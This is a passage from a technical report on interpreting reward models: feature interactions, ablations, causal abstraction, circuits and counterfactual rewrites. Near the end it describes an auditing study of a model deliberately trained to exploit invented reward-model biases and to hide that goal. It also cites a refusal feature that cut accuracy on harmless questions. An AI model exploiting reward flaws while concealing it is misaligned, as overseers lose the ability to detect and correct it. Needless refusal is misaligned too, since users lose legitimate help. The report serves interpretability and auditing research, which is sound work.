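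Across 18 combinations of model and behaviour, the additive formula left 1.5 to 8.2% of the variance unexplained for the median prompt. Adding pairs raised the average rank correlation between predicted and actual results from 0.978 to 0.996. Replacing the 120 pairs with 120 random groups of three gave worse predictions in all 18 cases, so the improvement did not come just from having more coefficients.

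How well the additive formula worked depended on both the features and the layer. It did worse in every case when Ma and colleagues divided the same activity along random directions instead of SAE features. For verb agreement in Mistral-7B, it left 12% of the variance unexplained with random directions, compared with 2% with SAE features. In early layers, the formula left 11 to 28% unexplained. This share was smaller in the last layer tested for eight of nine comparisons, partly because less of the network remained to combine the features.

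Larger changes can be much less additive. Ma and colleagues also added 16 published feature directions to Llama-3.1-8B, each at a different layer, and measured accuracy on 1,400 exam questions. The additive formula left 64% of the variance unexplained, and the pairwise formula left 39%. Some of the unexplained variance may be noise from individual questions flipping between right and wrong, but the effects of single edits may not reliably predict the effect of a large combined edit.

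*Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested a single pair of features, both for French. In some layers, removing both raised the model's error on French text by more than the two separate removals combined. The paper calls the features synergistic, but the two-by-two test gives a negative interaction in terms of performance, as with the two apology features. Each feature may therefore partly compensate for the loss of the other.

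### Choosing among 44,850 pairs

Suppose a researcher has 300 candidate features from a middle layer, which form 300 · 299 / 2 = 44,850 pairs. Testing every pair on one response takes one run with nothing removed, 300 single ablations and 44,850 joint ablations, for a total of 45,151 runs. For 400 responses, that is about 18 million runs. If a GPU can score 20 responses a second, the job takes about ten and a half days. The same features form 4,455,100 groups of three, so testing every triple is impractical.

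Only pairs of features that are active on the same response need to be measured, which eliminates most of the runs. An SAE feature that is inactive on a response is already at zero, so ablating it changes nothing and all its interactions on that response are zero. If 20 of the 300 features are active on a typical response, they form only 190 pairs. The total falls to 211 runs per response, or 70 minutes for all 400 responses.

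Two features can be active together without interacting. *PolySAE* (2026) trains SAEs with extra terms for products of features, and the products they learn do not simply reflect how often the features occur together. One learned product combines "coffee" and "star" in texts about Starbucks.

Rare features need a different approach because they seldom occur together. If two independent features are each active on 5% of responses, both will be active on only about one response in 400. The researcher can run 100,000 responses through the model once, record which features are active on each, and test the pair on the 250 or so where both are.

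If the list is still too long, the researcher can shorten it, but using single ablations alone would discard both apology features. Shapley values would keep them, because each would get 0.5. Oh instead measures each feature's interaction with all the others taken together, which takes only a few runs per feature, and then tests pairs among the 12 features with the highest results. This can miss a feature that has an interaction of +1 with one feature and −1 with another, because the two cancel.

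Gradients offer another shortcut. The mixed second derivative of the reward measures how the slope for one feature changes with another, and a single extra backward pass computes it for one feature paired with all the rest. Covering every pair takes 300 passes per response instead of 44,850 ablations. Like attribution patching, the derivative describes only small changes, so the top pairs still need real ablations. Some pairs that are active on nearby words are also worth ablating. *Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues, 2024) found that words in GPT-2 and BERT interact more strongly when they are close together, and the same may be true of features.

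### Fitting the pairs and reporting the gain

As with single features, the researcher should choose pairs on one set of prompts and measure them on another, because about 2,240 of the 44,850 pairs would pass a test at the 5% level by chance. If the ablation replaces features with values from other responses, all four runs should use the same replacements. Aghilar and colleagues show that this usually makes the estimate less noisy.

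The researcher can then remove random subsets of the shortlisted features from each response, as Ma and colleagues did, and fit the reward with and without the pairs. For 30 features, the additive formula has 31 coefficients and the pairwise one has 466. Too few subsets would make the pairs look useless. When Ma and colleagues fitted 137 coefficients to 160 subsets, including pairs improved the ranking in only 9 of 18 cases, but with 224 subsets it did so in all 18. At that ratio of subsets to coefficients, 30 features would need about 760 subsets.

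Removing half the features at once may also push the network into an unnatural state. When Ma and colleagues removed only half of each feature's activity, the results became more additive in eight of nine cases. Researchers should therefore report how much they removed and repeat the fit after removing less.

The main result to report is how much variance each formula explains on new prompts, both overall and on the responses where the two formulas' predictions differ most, such as polite wrong answers under reward B.

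## Stating the combination as a causal model and testing it

The two-by-two test can show that two features interact, but many computations could produce the same interaction. To claim that a network uses a particular computation, a researcher can write it as a causal model. A causal model consists of variables, arrows from each variable to the ones it affects, and a formula for every variable with an incoming arrow. Anyone can then change a variable in the model, calculate the resulting score, and check whether the matching change in the network gives the same score.

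### From a claim to a causal model

Rewards A and B from the first section have the same causal diagram, with arrows from correctness and politeness to the reward. They differ only in their formulas, which are R = 1.5C + 0.5P for A and R = C + CP for B. A causal diagram without formulas therefore cannot show how features combine.

A causal model can also include intermediate steps. The first section described two networks that compute reward B, one with a bonus for "correct and polite" and one with a penalty for "correct and curt". As causal models, they are:

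Bonus network: M = C · P, R = C + M

Penalty network: D = C · (1 − P), R = 2C − D

M is 1 when the answer is correct and polite, and D is 1 when it is correct and curt. As long as C and P are each either 0 or 1, any given answer gets the same score from both networks, so a researcher can't tell the networks apart from scored answers alone and has to change M or D directly.

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops a general theory of when a simple model correctly describes a network. The researcher pairs each variable in the simple model with some part of the network's internal activity. This pairing is called an alignment. The simple model is a causal abstraction of the network if changing its variables always has the same result as making the matching changes in the network.

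### Swapping one variable between two answers

The usual test is an interchange intervention, which *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes using a base input and a source input. The researcher runs the network on the source, records the activity that represents one variable, and then runs the network on the base with that activity in place of the base's own. This is activation patching, except that the researcher first uses the causal model to predict the result.

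Suppose the base is a correct, polite answer, which scores 2 under both rewards, and the source is a wrong, curt answer to the same prompt. The predictions are:

| Variable taken from the source | Change under A | Change under B |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | −1.5 | −2 |
| Politeness | −0.5 | −1 |
| Both | −2 | −2 |

Swapping only correctness should lower the score to 0.5 if the network computes reward A and to 0 if it computes reward B. Swapping both variables can't distinguish A from B, because the predicted score is the same for both.

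The researcher has to make the swap before the network combines the two features. In the bonus network, swapping correctness in an early layer also changes M, and the score falls by 2. If the researcher makes the swap after the network has computed M, M keeps its old value of 1 and the score falls by only 1. That result fits neither A nor B, so the researcher might wrongly reject the correct formula.

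The same procedure can test the intermediate step. M is 1 in the base and 0 in the source, so swapping M in the bonus network lowers the score by 1. D is 0 in both answers, so swapping D in the penalty network does not change the score.

Swaps that should have no effect are also worth making. If the source answer is correct and curt, swapping its correctness into a correct, polite answer should leave the score at 2. If the score falls, the activity that the researcher took for correctness also contains information about politeness.

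### Finding the variables in the network

In the simplest alignment, each variable has its own neurons. Features usually spread over many neurons, however, so researchers more often look for directions. If a direction u of length 1 represents the variable, the swap replaces the base's vector h with

h′ = h + (u · hₛ − u · h) u,

where hₛ is the source's vector. This changes how far h extends along u and leaves everything at right angles to u alone. The direction could come from an SAE feature.

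A researcher can also learn the directions with distributed alignment search (DAS), which Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. DAS applies an adjustable rotation to h, swaps some of the rotated coordinates and rotates the result back. Over many swaps, it adjusts the rotation to bring the network's output closer to the causal model's prediction. The training loss for language models measures errors in the predicted word, but for a reward model it could be the squared difference between the predicted and observed scores.

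A causal model may agree with the network under swaps without showing where the network represents each variable. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes this point about general causal abstractions and contrasts them with constructive ones, which assign each variable its own separate block of the network. A claim about one feature's role in the reward requires a constructive abstraction.

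### Measuring the match for a numerical score

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the proportion of swaps after which the causal model and the network give the same output. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), an IIA of 100% means the causal model describes the network exactly, and a lower IIA means the description is approximate.

This works when the output is a word or a yes-or-no answer. Two reward scores will almost never be identical, so a reward model needs a measure of how far apart they are. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, defines fidelity as 1 minus the average discrepancy, where the discrepancy can be any measure between 0 and 1. A suitable one for rewards is

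discrepancy = min( |Δ − Δ̂| / s, 1 ),

where Δ is the observed change in score, Δ̂ is the predicted change, and s is a scale chosen in advance, such as the typical gap between two responses to one prompt. Using changes in score removes any constant that depends only on the prompt.

Suppose a network computes reward B exactly, and a researcher tests A as an explanation with s = 2. In the three swaps in the table, A is wrong by 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so its fidelity is 0.83. This score is fairly high even though A failed both of the swaps that could have shown it was wrong. If the researcher instead counts predictions within 0.25 points as correct, A gets one out of three.

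The choice of swaps also affects the result. Asiaee considers a design that swaps each variable independently with probability p and notes that changing p changes the claim. For the same base and source, A's fidelity is 0.875 when p = 0.5 but 0.955 when p = 0.1, because 81% of the tests then swap nothing. Researchers should report each type of swap separately, along with the fidelity of at least one rival formula.

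Asiaee also calculates that 738 randomly drawn tests are enough to estimate fidelity to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, but only if the researcher fixes the number of tests beforehand. Someone who checks the results along the way and stops when they look good needs a wider margin, about 0.11 after 738 tests with Asiaee's simplest method. A more refined method needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in Asiaee's experiments.

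Researchers can test suspected failures, such as polite wrong answers, more often without biasing the estimate. They draw some tests from the original plan and the rest from the suspicious cases, then weight each test to correct for how often they chose it. If they draw half from each, no weight exceeds 2.

### Circuits as a finer causal model

A causal model with two or three variables leaves out how the network computes them. A circuit fills in some of that detail. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) defines a circuit as a small part of the network's computation, consisting of components and their connections, that is causally responsible for a behaviour. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, 12 MLPs and about 32,000 such connections. To find a circuit, researchers choose a behaviour and a way to measure it, then remove connections as long as the measure stays close to its original value.

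For a reward model, the search can start at the reward head and work backwards. The head might read a "correct and polite" feature in the last layer. That feature might depend on a "correct" feature and a "polite" feature in earlier layers, which might depend on features of particular words.

One way to trace these links is to build a sparse feature circuit. The researcher trains SAEs at several layers, uses attribution patching to estimate each feature's effect on the output, and drops features with small effects. For each remaining pair, the researcher estimates how much of the earlier feature's effect passes through the later one, and draws an arrow if the amount is large enough. The SAEs' reconstruction errors stay in the graph as nodes, so the graph also shows how much influence passes through activity that no feature describes.

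That share can be large. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting a single SAE from that time into a language model lowered its performance to about that of a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power. A feature circuit needs SAEs at several layers, which could reduce performance further.

To build an attribution graph, the researcher replaces the MLPs with transcoders, which are networks trained to reproduce an MLP's output using sparse features. The researcher also keeps the attention patterns and normalization fixed for one input. Each feature's input is then an exact sum of contributions from earlier features, plus terms for constants and errors. These contributions are the arrows in the graph. The researcher keeps the strongest arrows and tests them by changing features in the original network.

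An attribution graph describes one input at a time, so it can hide an interaction between features. In the bonus network, the neuron for "correct and polite" computes ReLU(C + P − 1). For a correct, polite answer, the graph has an arrow of strength 1 from correctness, another from politeness, and a constant of −1, which looks like a sum. For a wrong, polite answer, the neuron is inactive and drops out of the graph. To discover that both features are necessary, a researcher must compare graphs for different answers or notice the threshold.

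Holding attention constant can also hide interactions. An attention head sets how much it reads from an earlier token by multiplying a "query" vector from the current token by a "key" vector from the earlier one, so a feature in the query can change the effect of a feature in the key. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, report that Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when the user expressed a harmful purpose. A "refusal" feature in the query and "harm detection" features in the keys together reduced attention to the correct answer. Suppressing only the refusal feature raised accuracy back to 93%. These results are preliminary and come from a chatbot, but a reward model built from a similar network could combine harm and correctness in the same way.

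### Faithfulness and completeness

A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the full network's output when the researcher replaces everything outside it. Khadka measures this for language models by comparing predicted word probabilities. For a reward model, a natural equivalent is

faithfulness = 1 − Σ(d − d_circuit)² / Σ(d − d_empty)².

Here d is the full model's reward difference for a pair of responses, d_circuit is the difference with everything outside the circuit replaced, and d_empty is the difference with everything replaced. If replacing everything gives both responses the same score, this measure equals the share of variance explained in reward differences from earlier in the report.

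A circuit is complete if it includes everything the network uses for the behaviour. A circuit that contains only one of the two redundant apology features from the previous section is perfectly faithful on responses where both are active. But it is incomplete, because removing that feature changes the circuit's score and leaves the full network's score the same.

Khadka makes a similar check on seven simple behaviours in GPT-2 Small, such as choosing the right pronoun. An automated method found circuits of 480 to 1,175 connections for these behaviours. Removing one of these circuits left almost none of the behaviour, and random circuits of the same size, used as a control, had a faithfulness of zero. Even these simple behaviours needed hundreds of connections, so a circuit for judging whether an answer is good would probably be much larger.

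### Which features survive inside a reward model

In *Compression at a Cost* (ICML 2026), Liu and Shukla study what happens to features at a reward model's information bottleneck, a layer trained to pass on as little information as possible while still predicting preferences. In theory, the bottleneck should remove features that only happen to correlate with preference. They trained SAEs on the activity just before and just after the bottleneck, and varied how strongly training penalised the information passing through.

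All the tracked spurious features disappeared, but the safety features also weakened. The best version with a bottleneck had a lower average score on RewardBench than an ordinary reward model.

This comparison identifies the features that reach the later stage, but a circuit would also show which earlier features build them and how the head combines them. A feature could also seem to disappear because the second SAE failed to find it. A more direct test would be to ablate the spurious features before the bottleneck and check that the reward stays the same.

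### Alignments that fit anything

The first objection to causal abstraction is that it may be too easy to pass. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under five assumptions, some alignment will perfectly match any algorithm to any network, provided that the alignment can be as complicated as necessary. They assume that:

- the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can
- every input produces a different internal state in each layer
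- every output is reachable from some state in each layer
- the network has enough room to place the algorithm's variables in the right order
- the network already gives the algorithm's outputs on ordinary inputs

The alignment itself can then decode the inputs from their internal states, compute what the algorithm would output after the swap, and map that output to a new state that makes the later layers produce it.

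Sutter and colleagues also found such alignments in practice, using Pythia language models and the name task from earlier. With a flexible nonlinear alignment, IIA reached 100% for models with random weights. In Pythia-410M, IIA was close to perfect throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000. Linear alignments came close to perfect IIA only in the fully trained model.

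This objection matters more for some questions about rewards than for others. A network that computes reward B gives a polite wrong answer 0 points, whereas A gives it 0.5. Because they disagree on an ordinary input, the theorem's last assumption fails and we can still reject A. But the bonus and penalty networks agree on the score of every answer, and even a linear alignment can fail to distinguish them. In the penalty network, C − D is 1 exactly when the answer is correct and polite, so it equals M, and R = 2C − D can be written as R = C + (C − D). A researcher who uses C and C − D as the two coordinates would therefore find that the penalty network passes every test designed for the bonus network.

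Swapping the neuron's own output, M or D, does distinguish the two descriptions. So they differ about what the neurons compute, but both are correct about the information available after that layer. The difference hardly matters for predicting what a policy will learn unless the features can take values between 0 and 1.

Sutter and colleagues point out that their theorem proves only that a perfect alignment exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. Testing on new prompts therefore helps, and so does restricting the alignment to linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) noted that nobody had yet found a causal variable that a pretrained large language model represents nonlinearly. That supports starting with linear maps, although Sutter and colleagues cite several studies suggesting that networks do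 encode some concepts nonlinearly.

Linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that they can link causally unrelated features to imitate a variable in the proposed model. In one test, a more flexible combination of a rotation and another linear map made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

A random network is a good control. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, and they recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives. For a reward model, a researcher could fit the same type of alignment between the trained network and each of A and B, and between B and a randomly initialised copy of the network. If B does well on new prompts in the trained network, but A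 does badly there and B does badly in the random copy, B's success is hard to attribute to the alignment.

### Directions that work through a dormant path

Like the unnatural patches described earlier, a swap can produce the predicted change through a path that the network does not normally use. Makelov and colleagues raised this problem in 2024 for patches that change only a few directions.

Suppose one number in h is 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, but no later layer uses it. A second number is 0 for every real answer, but raising it by 1 would raise the reward by 4 points. Swapping either number alone between a correct answer and a wrong one doesn't change the reward. But if a researcher swaps along the direction halfway between them, the correct answer's state moves from (1, 0) to (0.5, −0.5), and the reward falls by 2 points. Reward B predicts exactly this fall for correctness,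 even though neither number affects the reward on real answers.

The researcher can detect this by swapping both numbers together, which changes the state from (1, 0) to (0, 0) and does not change the reward. A direction is suspicious if swapping it has a large effect but swapping a larger space that contains it has little or no effect.

Sutter and colleagues say that other researchers have published counterarguments to some of these criticisms. One reasonable reply is that a real feature's direction can also lie partly in a region that later layers ignore, so finding such a part doesn't prove the feature is an illusion. The comparison with the larger space is more informative because it tests whether the effect depends on an unnatural state.

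### A high faithfulness score and the wrong circuit

The result of evaluating a circuit can depend on what the researcher substitutes for everything outside it, because the substitution changes the inputs to the components inside. In the bonus network, suppose a circuit includes the neuron for M but leaves out the components that detect politeness. If the researcher replaces politeness with its average of 0.5, the neuron computes ReLU(C − 0.5) and the reward becomes 1.5C. If the researcher uses zero instead, the reward becomes C, so the weight of correctness falls from 1.5 to 1 although the network is the same.

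*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang et al., 2026) tested whether such effects can give the wrong circuit a higher faithfulness score. It compared pairs of circuits of the same size, found by the same automated method, and checked whether the more faithful circuit in each pair also agreed more often with the full model's answers on new prompts or, in one numerical task, gave more valid answers.

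Across four methods and four language-model tasks, the worse circuit had the higher faithfulness score in 13.2 to 24.4% of pairs, even when the replacement activity came from other real prompts. Most of these mistakes were small, with an average loss of 1 to 2 percentage points. When Geng and colleagues made their own variations of a known circuit for comparing years, replacing activity with zeros instead of real activity raised the error rate from 4.4% to 53.4%, with an average loss of 25.5 points.

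They then took 100 of these mistakes and restored some of the full model's original activity outside the circuits. In 96 cases, they found a restoration that corrected the ranking, and it also worked on new prompts. This supports their explanation, but the search tried up to 50 restorations per case, so the strength of the evidence depends on how often the same search would reverse a correct ranking.

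These comparisons rank circuits only by how good their answers are. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match a model's outputs without recovering its mechanism. A circuit that reproduces a reward model's scores has passed only a test of behaviour. To support a claim about how the features combine, it should also predict the results of swaps inside the circuit, for more than one type of replacement.

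### Whether a complete account is realistic

Researchers disagree about whether to keep trying to explain whole networks in this way. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team used to focus on fully understanding models by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how those interact. Over the past year, the team has moved towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons include the need to investigate unwanted behaviour and to monitor models that increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

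Others are more optimistic. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* reports that circuits in specially trained sparse models are often simple enough to understand fully in a day's work, but acknowledges that the ablation test used on them is not the strictest available. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that even ordinary networks are much easier to interpret than most researchers believe. Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of its neurons have one main function, counting positive and negative activity separately. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) replies that nobody outside the leading labs knows whether this holds for those labs' unpublished architectures.

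If Cammarata is right, the parts of a reward model will become much easier to find and name. But even though the neuron in the bonus network already has one clear function, a researcher still has to discover that it requires both correctness and politeness, and work out how the head uses it.

A complete account of a large reward model is probably out of reach for now. The model recognises correct answers using much of the world knowledge in its underlying language model, and a complete account would have to include all of that. Explaining how the model combines correctness with politeness is a much smaller task. A researcher can treat correctness as a variable, find where the network represents it, and test what the later layers do with it, without explaining how the network computed it.

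## Checking the account against edited text, known rewards and trained policies

Contributions, ablations and swaps all depend on finding the right activity inside the network. But researchers can also use an account of how features combine to predict how the score changes when someone edits a response and what a policy will learn from the reward, and they can check both predictions from outside the network. They can also try the same methods on a model whose reward rule they already know.

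### Rewriting a response twice

Comparing the average scores of polite and curt responses, the easiest way to measure the effect of politeness, can give the wrong answer. If the curt responses in the data contain more typos, a reward model that penalizes typos but is unaffected by tone will still score the polite responses higher on average.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, avoid this by measuring the average treatment effect:

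ATE = E[ r(x, y(1)) − r(x, y(0)) ].

Here y(1) and y(0) are two versions of the same response that differ only in the attribute being studied. The data contain only one version, so GPT-4o is told to write the other by changing only that attribute.

When GPT-4o is asked to change one attribute of a text, it can change others too. One film review in the experiments started with a vowel, was full of typos and scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. A researcher who trusted this comparison would conclude that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points.

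Reber and colleagues therefore have GPT-4o rewrite the rewrite to change the attribute back. The second rewrite of the review starts with a vowel again, has no typos and also scores −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of zero.

The same thing happens with politeness. In this example, politeness is worth 0.5 points and the clean-up that comes with any rewrite is worth 0.4:

| Original response | Original score | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Effect from one rewrite | Effect from two |
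|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | 2.0 | 1.9 (curt) | 2.4 (polite) | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Curt | 1.5 | 2.4 (polite) | 1.9 (curt) | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The errors from a single rewrite would cancel if the sample had equal numbers of polite and curt responses, with equally many typos in each group. To test a case where the errors don't cancel, Reber and colleagues added typos only to reviews that start with a vowel. As they added more typos, the estimates from simple averages and single rewrites moved further from zero, while the estimate from double rewrites stayed close to it.

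The proof that RATE works assumes that the unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the reward simply adds to the effect of everything else. The second assumption is awkward here because we are trying to find out whether rewards are additive. If politeness adds 0.5 to the reward for clean text but only 0.1 for text with many typos, RATE will give about 0.5 even for messy responses, because it compares cleaned-up versions of them.

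### Results on leading reward models

Reber and colleagues tested several high-scoring models from RewardBench. Simple averages gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller effects for sentiment. They suggest that reward models' well-known preference for long answers may be mainly an artifact of simple averages. NCSOFT built one of the models to correct length bias and other faults in an earlier model, FsfairX. By RATE's estimates, the newer model improved less on length than simple averages indicate, and may have started to penalise complexity.

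The length result depends on what the rewriter adds. A rewriter told to make a response longer and change nothing else can add little except padding. A small effect therefore suggests that padding does little to raise these models' scores, but they could still give higher scores to answers that are longer because they contain more detail.

RATE can also provide evidence about interactions. Reber and colleagues estimate an attribute's effect separately for responses that have it and responses that lack it. Suppose 80% of polite answers and 40% of curt ones are correct. Under reward B from the first section, where politeness counts only in correct answers, the average effect of politeness is 0.8 for the polite answers and 0.4 for the curt ones. Under reward A, which adds correctness and politeness, the average effect is 0.5 for both groups.

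Splitting the responses by correctness is a more direct test. Under B, RATE should give an effect of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, and the difference is the interaction from the two-by-two test. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60, so the rewrites are cheap enough to run this test on a large scale.

### Explaining one comparison

RATE averages over many responses, so it cannot explain why a reward model preferred one particular response to another. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, look for edits that reverse a single preference. For each of 15 attributes, such as harmlessness and verbosity, GPT-4o finds the relevant words and rewrites the preferred response to make it worse, or the rejected response to make it better. They call an edit that flips the preference a counterfactual and one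 that doesn't a semifactual.

In one example, two reward models both preferred a response that protected the privacy of a phone number's owner. The first model reversed its preference after edits to attributes such as appropriateness and assertiveness, while the second did so only after edits to sensitivity and informativeness, so their shared preference apparently depended on different attributes. In another example, the second model correctly preferred a refusal to help with betting on dog fights, but scored the refusal higher when an edit made it disrespectful or factually wrong.

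The proportion of preferences that flip is a poor measure of an attribute's weight, because it depends partly on how close the paired responses are in reward. If politeness is worth 1 point, removing it from the preferred response reverses the preference when that response leads by 0.5 points but not when it leads by 1.5. Jiang and colleagues also rewrite each response only once, so unintended changes such as corrected typos can affect the result. Their method also leaves some comparisons unexplained. On a dataset with long responses, it found preference-reversing edits to each of the two responses in only 33% of comparisons.

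### Behaviours that count in only one direction

A fixed list of attributes can miss those that nobody thought to include. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead train a language model to read two responses and describe, without a preset list, behaviours that could explain the reward model's preference. They test each behaviour by adding it to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one. If the behaviour does explain the preference, the first edit should raise the score and the second should lower it. They then train the language model further, based on which of its descriptions passed both tests.

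For FsfairX, this training raised the share of descriptions that passed both tests from 32% to 48%. Jiang and colleagues' method reached 21%. For each of the three reward models in the study, more than half of even the best explainer's descriptions failed at least one test.

Some of these failures could be interactions. The best explainer's descriptions passed the adding test 65% of the time and the removing test 59% of the time, and 27% passed exactly one. A description of politeness under reward B would often pass only the removing test, since removing politeness from a correct answer lowers the score but adding it to a wrong answer has no effect. An explainer that learns to prefer descriptions that pass both tests will tend to leave out such behaviours. A failed rewrite would produce the same pattern, so someone would have to read the rewrites to tell which explanation is right.

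### When the feature has an effect and the text does not

Suppose ablating a feature labelled "polite" lowers the score by 0.5, but RATE finds that making responses curt changes nothing. There are several possible reasons:

- The label is wrong. The feature might respond to a closing offer of further help, which the rewrites leave in place.
- The rewrites change something else that cancels the effect. Polite versions may be wordier, and the reward model may take off 0.5 for that.
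- The ablation put the network into a state that no real text produces.
- The two tests used different texts, such as correct answers for the ablation and wrong ones for the rewrites.

The researcher can distinguish these explanations by recording the feature's activity before and after each rewrite. If the activity hardly changes while the tone clearly does, the label is wrong. If the activity changes but the score doesn't, the researcher can set the feature back to its old value in the rewritten response. A score change of about 0.5 would then show that the feature affects the score and that something else in the rewrite cancels its effect. If the score still doesn't change, the last two explanations become more likely.

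Whatever the reason, the researcher has to withdraw the claim that politeness raises the reward on those texts, though the feature itself may still raise it. A policy can change only its text, so the text's effect on the reward matters more than the feature's for predicting what the policy will learn.

### Testing the methods on a known reward

If researchers know the true reward rule, they can check whether an interpretability method recovers it. In the earlier experiment, the rule was a clipped sum of word scores, and the probes mostly failed to recover it.

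In the grid game that Michaud and colleagues studied, the true reward depends on whether the agent, in the picture taken after a move, covers the goal's position in the picture taken before it. They made a saliency map, which shows how much the output responds to a small change in each pixel. The network responded mainly to the second picture, so it could not be computing the true reward, which requires both. This led them to the rule described earlier, an output of 0 if a goal is visible and 1 otherwise, which they confirmed with hand-made pictures.

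In those pictures, the output was slightly negative with two visible goals and a large negative number when many goals filled the grid, whereas the rule predicts 0 however many goals are visible. Each extra goal seems to lower the output, though not by a fixed amount, since that would give −1 for two goals. The training games had only one goal each, so the training data didn't determine what the network should do with more.

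The saliency map was useful mainly because Michaud and colleagues followed it up. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 46 claims about game-playing agents that relied on saliency maps, and only three came with further experimental evidence. In Breakout, for example, a strong response around a gap in the bricks suggests that the agent aims for gaps, but when Atrey and colleagues moved the gap, the response did not reliably follow it.

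Wehner and colleagues automated the search for revealing examples in their game about a burning building. Their program produces two short stretches of play that start from the same state and shows the average reward for each. To measure how much someone could learn from these pairs, they trained a small neural network on 800 of them, using 46 hand-made features such as the average distance from an object. Its predictions for new pairs had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the learned reward, explaining at most 36% of the variance. The features may have left out important information, and the reward was noisy. Wehner and colleagues did not test whether people learn from these examples.

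### Anthropic's auditing game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues set a similar test for human investigators, using a policy instead of a reward model. They invented 52 biases of reward models, such as higher scores for recipes that contain chocolate and lower scores for advice to see a doctor. They trained a language model on synthetic documents that described these biases as real. Then they trained it to exploit 47 of them, partly with a simulated reward model that had those biases. They also trained it to hide what it was doing.

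Four teams, who knew none of this, had to work out what was wrong with the model:

| Team | Access | What led to the discovery | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data and SAEs | An SAE feature | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, training data and SAEs | Prefilled answers and SAE features | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data | Prefilled answers and keyword searches | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation only | No discovery | More than 70 |

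In a prefilled answer, the investigator writes the first few words and the model continues. Team 3 wrote the start of a "hidden scratchpad", and some continuations mentioned reward models. A keyword search for that term would have led the team to the synthetic documents, but they found them slightly sooner through an accidental clue, a fictional name that appeared in several places.

The member of Team 1 who found the answer gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which SAE features became active. One of them was also active on the synthetic documents. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues later found a simpler way to locate these documents without SAEs. They used a small separate model to search the training data for text similar in meaning to the same sentence, and a synthetic document came 20th in the results.

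The SAE did better on transcripts in which the model exploited a bias without mentioning AI. The search by meaning usually failed on these transcripts, but features linked to the biases were active. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues concluded that interpretability can help with audits in principle, but that they would need more blind tests to know whether it helps in practice.

They also strengthened and weakened features to see which ones cause the model to exploit a bias. The sizes of the effects usually made sense, but the signs were often wrong, and some features linked to a bias seemed to suppress the behaviour. They could not explain this. A single intervention may therefore not be enough to determine a feature's sign.

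In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the training with Llama 3.3 70B. Simple questioning methods revealed almost nothing about the hidden behaviour. But in a public SAE that had not been trained on the synthetic documents, one feature was active when the model exploited several different biases. In the original Llama, the same feature responds to chemistry and other technical text. Sheshadri and colleagues did not run a new auditing game, so it isn't clear that a team would have recognised what the feature meant.

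Teams in the original game had to list the biases, but they did not have to work out whether the effects of two biases in one response add together. Testing that requires a model whose rule for combining biases is known.

### Models with planted rules

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small language models to follow random decision trees. Each model reads ten facts, for example about a car, and answers yes or no. The answer depends on one to four of the facts, and the effect of one can depend on another, as with correctness and politeness in reward B. Another language model, the investigator, is then given ten of the answers, sometimes along with the output of an interpretability method, and has to work out the rule. The table shows the investigator's results for models that were not trained to explain their answers. RelP is a gradient-based method related to attribution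 patching. The F1 score is 100% if the investigator names exactly the right facts.

| Facts in the rule | Accuracy, answers only | Accuracy with SAE features | Accuracy with RelP | F1, answers only | F1 with RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4% | 94.1% | 96.6% | 92.5% | 98.6% |
| 2 | 83.9% | 81.3% | 90.4% | 75.5% | 90.2% |
| 3 | 64.5% | 65.9% | 70.9% | 44.5% | 67.9% |
| 4 | 57.2% | 58.0% | 60.8% | 34.0% | 56.7% |

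When the rule used four facts, RelP raised the F1 score by almost 23 points but accuracy on new cases by less than 4. The investigator had learned much more about which facts matter than about how they combine. A four-fact tree has 15 branching points, and ten examples cannot cover them all.

SAE features gave no reliable improvement. This may be partly because Zhong and colleagues used public SAEs for Gemma 2 without adapting them to the newly trained models. The results also come from one small language model and from yes-or-no answers instead of scores.

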